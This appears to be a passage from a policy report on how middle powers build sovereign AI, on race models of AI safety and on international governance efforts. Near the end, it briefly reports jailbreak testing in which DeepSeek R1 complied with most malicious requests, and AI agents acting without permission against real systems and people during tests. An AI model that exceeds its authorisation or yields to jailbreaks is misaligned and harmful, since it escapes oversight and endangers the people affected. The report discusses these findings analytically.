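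To get the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The break is incomplete, since one of the Emirati projects in CNAS's index builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE is also buying into American developers. Its AI fund, MGX, planned to invest $8 billion to $10 billion a year, mostly in the United States. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing investing in OpenAI's next financing round. Like SoftBank's stake, such an investment would bring a share of the profits but no guarantee of access.

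Hosting data centres has also made the UAE a target. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Sources told Reuters that the UAE government now expects to spread the later phases across the country, add air defences and perhaps put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Electricity is another constraint, because the full campus could need power equal to up to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

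Saudi Arabia has a similar plan but has kept more Chinese suppliers. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which intends to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years and is setting up a $5 billion AI zone with Amazon. Chatham House, a London think tank, says Humain emphasizes Arabic models and independence from both superpowers, but notes that Huawei supports much of the government's cloud computing. Having suppliers from two rival countries helps only if one could replace the other, and Huawei could not soon replace Nvidia because it has put off selling its AI chips abroad. So far, Humain's models have been less notable than its planned chip purchases.

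### Backing one company

On 29 October 2026 Canada promised to buy up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion) of shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs by 2030 and commit C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in the country (Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*). The government will pay in stages and check progress. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, presents such stakes as a way to stop promising companies from leaving (Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*).

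Cohere is well behind the frontier, but according to the announcement, the investment will lead to "far more advanced models". At the price South Korea has budgeted, C$1.7 billion would buy about 4,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, fewer than half as many as in the Korean frontier programme. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the whole financing round may reach C$7 billion. Cohere also trails in Canada, where three American companies supply most of the AI models that businesses use.

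This is probably the federal government's largest ever investment in the shares of a single private technology company. Riehl (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, reports that policy experts question such a large bet on one company, and that investors still don't know what milestones Cohere must meet or how much control the government gets. South Korea at least compared several teams' models before cutting the number of teams it supported. Canada's staged payments offer some protection, but it's hard to judge how much while the milestones are undisclosed. Nvidia, the main American chip supplier, is also investing in Cohere, so it will own part of the company meant to make Canada more independent.

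France's champion, Mistral, has relied more on private companies. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded it in Paris in 2023. The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and became Mistral's largest shareholder. In August 2026 ASML and four other organizations, including the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, bought several years of computing capacity from data centres that Mistral had not yet built (Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). Mistral plans to build 1 gigawatt, which would cost about $30 billion at the price of Stargate UAE. The advance orders should make it easier for Mistral to borrow that much, but its customers share the risk that it builds late or not at all.

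In October, Mistral said its new model, ML4, would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026). If that is true, the French model has overtaken South Korea's Motif 3, which held that position in the summer. But the claim is Mistral's own, and the company concedes that the best Chinese open models are stronger.

Mistral needs Nvidia's chips, and nobody can make those chips without ASML's machines. In principle, ASML gives Europe more bargaining power than any language model could, but that power is hard to use against the United States because the machines contain essential American components. Washington has already used its influence to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

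### Shared machines and open models

The European Union spreads its support across many countries. In December 2024 it announced seven "AI factories", public computing centres for startups and researchers, with a total budget of €1.5 billion. Two months later it proposed up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, as part of a €200 billion plan. Of that, €50 billion was to be public money, and the rest depended on private investors. By mid-2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, so at least 11 could not get a gigafactory. A single site that size would have twice as many chips as India's national pool. All of those chips would be foreign unless European chip designers progress much faster than they have so far.

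Europe's shared model project, OpenEuroLLM, is much smaller. It brings together 20 organizations to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others by 2028. Its budget is €37.4 million, or less than €2 million per organization, plus time on public supercomputers.

Germany's Soofi project is run by a smaller consortium of research institutes and startups. It began in late 2025 with about €20 million from the economy ministry and a plan to train an open model with roughly 100 billion parameters on about 1,000 Nvidia chips at a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich. Each remaining team in South Korea's contest gets about the same number of chips. About 1,000 chips are enough to train a respectable model and give German industry an alternative, but not to follow the frontier closely.

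In Switzerland, two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus on their own large supercomputer. They released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss AI Initiative published the training data, code and methods as well as the weights, so another country could reproduce the model, not just run it.

The researchers trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens. All 70 billion parameters are active for every token, so the rule of thumb gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the figure for DeepSeek's V3. At the speed SK Telecom planned, renting the chips would cost about $14 million. V3 is clearly the stronger model, although it came out nine months earlier.

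*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year but has weaknesses on important tasks. Version 1.5 added step-by-step reasoning in October 2026, two years after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model.

Ticino trained Apertus further to translate the canton's confidential documents, and the resulting model beats Meta's larger Llama Scout at that task. This is the best argument for Apertus, but the canton could have adapted a Llama model in the same way, so the result is better evidence for adapting a model to its task than for training one from scratch. Apertus also comes with a full account of its training data, which Ticino could not have got from Meta. It still runs on foreign chips, but its users do not depend on a foreign company to publish the next version.

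### Creating demand

Britain is home to a frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, but does not control it. DeepMind began as a British company, and Google has owned it since 2014. Chatham House considers fully home-grown capability economically and practically unrealistic for Britain. The government plans to use a mixture of public computers, private ones in Britain and computing capacity abroad.

The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund supports young British companies with investment, supercomputer time and help with recruitment. Through a separate £180 million scheme, the government acts as an early customer. It describes a problem, pays a company to develop a solution and can then buy the result. 김 reports that the first two contracts, in December 2026, went to Doubleword and Arondite. Doubleword will spend 18 months reducing the cost of running AI models on national computers, and will compare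 open and closed models for government use. Arondite will make it possible to add new AI models to existing defence systems without replacing those systems.

Neither contract will produce a rival to GPT-6.2, but both would make it easier for the government to switch suppliers.

Singapore has openly declined to compete at the frontier. In November 2026 the head of the Korean office of its Economic Development Board said the country was not a suitable place to develop frontier models. Singapore instead invites foreign AI companies to test their technology in its industries and sell the results worldwide. The government had planned to spend about $740 million on AI over five years.

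By broad measures this has worked well. In October 2026 Boston Consulting Group compared more than 75 countries and regions on 33 indicators and placed Singapore in the top group of seven, with the United States, China, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Japan. The indicators include how ready an economy is to use AI, so they are weak evidence of the quality of a country's models. France and the UAE, which have put much more than Singapore into data centres and models, did not make the top group.

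Singapore still pays for SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, which now also builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Each new version starts from whichever open model suits it best, which keeps costs low and avoids reliance on any single developer. Singapore's overall approach depends on foreign companies continuing to publish good models and finding the country a convenient place to work.

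### Should middle powers combine?

These countries are often called middle powers, meaning states with the means to shape AI but no frontier developer of their own. One argument for joining forces is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do, so twenty separate efforts would pay for much the same work twenty times. A joint project could also pay for more experiments, employ the best people from each country and offer its product to a larger market.

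Even so, the combined money would not go far at the frontier. These are the headline public commitments of five countries, at approximate exchange rates:

| Programme | Public money |
|---|---|
| Japan: Noetra | up to $6.2 billion over five years |
| South Korea: frontier programme | $3.5 billion |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion over five years |
| Canada: stake in Cohere | up to $1.2 billion |
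| Britain: Sovereign AI Fund | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion |

If these governments pooled all of this money in one project and spent it at once, it would cover Anthropic's computing costs for about four months, but it is also about eight times what SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had spent on servers by January 2025. Pooling could therefore pay for a strong follower, but to lead, the project would soon need customers on the scale of the American companies'. South Korea's government thinks it can afford to follow the Chinese developers by itself, so it has less reason to share control with others.

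Slow negotiation is a bigger risk for a shared European language model than for Airbus, the combination of several national aircraft industries that supporters of pooling often mention. An airliner sells for decades after its designers finish, so a few years of negotiation over who makes which part do little harm, but a language model can lose its advantage within months. OpenEuroLLM's timetable runs to 2028, and a model designed by agreement among 20 organizations could be out of date before they release it.

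BLOOM, an earlier joint effort, had a similar weakness. About 1,000 researchers from many countries worked on the open model, and French agencies provided computing time. It came out in 2022, two years after GPT-3, but scored lower than GPT-3 on Stanford University's broad set of tests. This may be partly because its developers divided its training among 46 human languages, which a national team would not have had to do.

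Chatham House identifies differences in values as another difficulty. Governments disagree about what a model should refuse to say, how open it should be and what the state may use it for. A partnership might include both democracies and monarchies such as the UAE. However, developers instil most of this behaviour in post-training, so several countries could pretrain one base model together and then each adapt its own copy to answer as it prefers. They would still have to agree on the pretraining data.

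Governments find it harder to agree on who gets the jobs and the machines. Canada attaches conditions about Canadian headquarters, staff and data centres to its funding, and other governments want the same for their taxpayers. The companies they support also compete with each other, since Cohere and Mistral both sell secure AI to businesses and governments that are wary of American suppliers. Military and intelligence agencies may want models that even allies cannot inspect.

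Pooling would also leave countries dependent on American chips. Twenty countries buying Nvidia's chips together might get better prices and would be harder for Washington to ignore in a dispute, but an American export ban could cut off all of them at once. A group that included South Korea, with its memory chips, and the Netherlands, with ASML, could threaten to retaliate, but their governments would have to act together even if it hurt their most valuable companies.

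Companies have found it easier to cooperate than governments have. On 2 December 2026, Mistral, ASML, Airbus, BMW, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens agreed in Paris to work together on computing infrastructure and industrial AI. Their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026), but that figure is a hope, and the agreement is only a pledge. The group is small and its members mostly complement one another, since Mistral builds models and others supply industrial data and customers.

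Open research requires even less agreement between countries, because a team abroad can reuse Apertus's data and code without a treaty, a shared budget or a decision about where to put the data centre. Apertus's Swiss developers held a summit in September 2026 on global collaboration for builders of open-source models, according to the Swiss AI Initiative.

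## Whether these states are racing, and what that does to safety

Joint projects are slow, which matters more if the countries involved are racing. A race could also make AI more dangerous, because a developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to skip tests.

### Racing, competing and insuring

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing strictly. A state races towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, if the main purpose of its AI work is to get there before others. A race also needs a clear goal, so governments that compare their economic growth are not in a GDP race.

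| Situation | What the state wants | How it responds when a rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Customers, investment and skilled people | Improves its products or finds a niche |
| Race | To reach a particular goal first | Speeds up or takes more risk |
| Arms race | Military strength relative to an enemy | Builds more or better weapons |
| Insurance against dependence | A usable fallback if supply stops | Hardly at all, if the fallback still works |

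A government can want several of these things at once. South Korea, for example, wants both a fallback for American models and customers for its own companies. Ordinary competition can also tempt companies to skip tests, but a state that only wants a fallback has little reason to hurry.

### The precipice model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how a race could lead to disaster. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

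score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected values are then:

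- if it overtakes: s − Δ
- if it lets the leader win: (1 − e) × s

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake, so it chooses:

s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least as large as e

By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep safety as high as 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff would be 0.2 whether it overtook or not. With enmity of 1, the leader can keep safety only as high as 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

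Δ measures the leader's head start in points, where one point is what a team gains by giving up all its precautions. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If dropping every precaution would save the follower 30 months, Δ is 0.2. If it would save only three months, Δ is 2, and the leader can be completely safe. Testing a finished model takes much less than 30 months, but a developer that insisted on understanding each model before building the next could lose years.

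Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the overall chance of disaster, before chance has set the teams' capabilities. They produce these results:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

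The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more relative to recklessness (a higher μ). Additional teams usually make it more dangerous. Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong.

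Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the first AI is so powerful that coming second is worth nothing in itself, which is the strongest version of the first-mover argument.

### Luck, secrecy and the loser's mistakes

In the precipice model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states:

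chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 98 percent chance if *m* is 20. When decisiveness is low, giving up safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states remain careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

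Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities or only their own. Knowing each other's is more dangerous when small leads settle the race, but safer when luck matters more, because states that learn they are far apart stop competing so hard. In one example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a real and public achievement, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they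 were chosen to fit the theory, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

AI developers know a lot about each other's released models, which anyone can test, and much less about the models the leading laboratories have not released. Their situation therefore falls between public and private knowledge.

Another extension of the model, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, counts the loser's precautions as much as the winner's. This fits AI better than Armstrong and colleagues' original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, because Moonshot's models can do harm whether or not Anthropic's came out first. In the extended model, states that know nothing about capabilities choose up to 50 percent less safety, because each state's caution protects it less when the other may cause the disaster anyway.

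### Do the middle powers fit the model?

These models describe competitors that think they might win, but few middle powers think they can. South Korea's frontier programme aims to match the leading Chinese open models, India would accept a fallback well short of Mythos, and Singapore does not want to develop frontier models at all. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that the United States and China are in a real race, while all other states are in a separate contest to manage their dependence on others and can get good enough AI without building a frontier model. He thinks most states are wrong to try to compete at the frontier. The official plans suggest that governments understand their position better than that, though some of their companies' announcements, such as Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, support his view.

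Middle powers respond to events abroad, but mostly to what the leaders do. India asked for proposals ten days after DeepSeek released R1, and South Korea added its frontier programme after Anthropic announced Mythos. There is much less sign that Japan speeds up because India does. South Korea competes with other middle powers because it wants to be one of the top three AI powers, but coming fourth would be embarrassing rather than disastrous. In the model's terms, enmity between these countries is low.

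That could change if governments began to judge their security by how strong their AI is compared with a particular enemy's. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect that this could start an arms race in which states also attack each other's supplies of chips, electricity and water. Their model is a diagram of causes without numbers, so it shows what might happen but not how likely it is. The Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf are an early example of the kind of attack they have in mind.

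In the precipice model, a distant follower barely affects the leader's safety. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. A new AI system from Sber or Sarvam doesn't change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so it gives neither of them a reason to take fewer precautions.

China is much closer, and it has clearly influenced American policy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who heard privately from senior Biden officials that every move served to keep China from winning. But beliefs about a trailing rival can matter more than its actual progress. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

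### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics think the race with China is largely a story that American companies tell to get what they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects the evidence:

- Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead.
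- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in support of looser copyright rules.
- Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Politicians use the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the White House adviser David Sacks said the model proved Trump right. R1 helped to justify fewer safety rules, though it cannot have caused Trump's decision.

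The idea of a race can justify opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must refuse to sell advanced chips to China to win, while Nvidia says the country must sell them. Each position suits the company's own interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

Transformer also argues that China's government is not racing towards AGI. The AI Plus policy does not mention AGI, the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh draws the same conclusion in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, but he worked with Transformer on the research behind its article, so the two are not independent. Transformer discloses that its main funder gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

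The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a race for control, so the United States must move as fast as possible. China's 2017 plan supports this reading better than anything Beijing has published since.

Stronger replies to the critics are that a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek want to build AGI regardless of the state's plans, which could change. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but thinks a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of them could do more harm than the threat.

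The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a different objection, that the race has no clear end. If American laboratories built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The lead would not last unless the first system immediately gave its owner a decisive advantage. This argument does not depend on Beijing's intentions, since it holds even if China is racing as hard as it can.

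On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the lobbying and probably right about the Chinese state. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do compete to be first with each new capability, and by the precipice model, the small gap between them should worry people most. Talk of a race with China increases the danger if it persuades politicians not to regulate these companies. It also has effects in China, where a participant at a conference in Shanghai said the American plan's opening words about a race for dominance made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

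### What followers do about safety

Many followers have made promises about safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. The signatories included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral, Cohere, and two organizations from the UAE.

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, graded eight companies' safety practices in December 2025. None got better than a C+. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got grades in the D range, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI. Being behind may therefore explain poor safety work better than nationality does. That would fit the idea that a team trying to catch up spends less on precautions. The low grades could also reflect smaller safety teams publishing less.

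Outside tests have found weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards. When American testers at CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards on a version of DeepSeek's R1 in September 2025, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. DeepSeek's later models may do better. China's political limits on chatbots do little to prevent this kind of misuse, because a model that avoids forbidden subjects can still help someone write malware.

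Some Chinese researchers study the more extreme risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of many Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication.

South Korea's national contest had no separate score for safety. LG published its model's results on two safety tests, but such benchmarks only show how a model responds to dangerous requests. They give little indication of what it could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. Anyone with the skill can remove them from an open-weight model.

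When a follower releases its model's weights openly, how soon it catches up affects safety. The organizations that got early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had about seven months to repair their software before a comparable hacking tool, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became free to download. A follower that catches up faster leaves less time for such repairs, even if it isn't trying to win a race and tests its own model carefully.

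The leaders' own safety record is not reassuring. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. Followers have disclosed fewer incidents, but they may also have done less to look for them.

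### What middle powers require by law

Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidelines and strategies of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the UAE. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four, but only 22 percent of the provisions were legally binding.

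Outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions in the study requires a model's developer to test it. Most binding duties fall on the companies that use AI, and bans apply to what people do with a system almost four times as often as to what the system can do. Authorities therefore usually have to wait until somebody has misused a system before they can act. Many countries have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none can act on what they find. The study leaves out military AI, whose rules are often secret.

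The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ to pretrain V4 Pro, just under that threshold, although post-training may have pushed the total over it. All the Korean and Indian models with published figures are far below the threshold. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the duty to assess and reduce risks starts at 10²⁶ operations, almost 60 times what SK Telecom used for A.X K2.

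High computation thresholds spare small developers work that might be pointless for a weak model. But developers who follow the leaders need less and less computation to reach a given capability, so a future model could be as dangerous as today's best and still fall below the threshold. A threshold based on test results would avoid this problem, provided someone was required to run the tests.

### Attempts at agreement

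An agreement could help even competitors that distrust each other. In the example with Δ = 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives the leader an expected value of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both promised complete safety, the leader would still win, there would be no disaster, and their expected values would rise to 1 and 0.5.

However, the follower would be tempted to cheat. If it cut its safety to just under 0.8 while the leader kept its promise, it would win the race, with an expected payoff of almost 0.8. Such an agreement therefore needs inspections. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it has no reason to sign.

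Governments have so far agreed mainly on principles. In 2023, 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of AI (PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has asked the G20 group of large economies for a global framework with human oversight, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in September, instead opens with AI's benefits for productivity and industry.

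Britain wants to put safety at the top of the agenda when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes as four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
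- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third guardrail is the most important for preventing the kind of cheating described above. The second should do more good than harm, even though information can increase risk in the precipice model, because a developer can report an accident without revealing how far ahead it is. None of the four guardrails limits how fast companies may develop AI.

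Burnham was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute knows of no method for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. If so, no one can yet make a model completely safe, however large their lead, and an agreement would also have to give researchers time to find such methods. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

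The compact has no force yet. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to take part. An agreement among middle powers alone would leave out nearly all the developers it is meant to restrain. Britain has also delayed its own AI law until there is international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids putting rules on British companies that foreign ones don't face, but if every country waited, none would act. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI.

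Binding rules have been hard to get, as in the most recent negotiation to reach a decision. In November 2026, members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In the early hours of 21 November, Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other members dropped them. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and did not settle whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and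 Russian opposition.

Russia could do this without a frontier model, because its influence came from the consensus rule. It also has a direct interest in the subject, since its drones can use small models and smuggled boards. States that want stricter rules could negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and South Korea never joined the landmine treaty.
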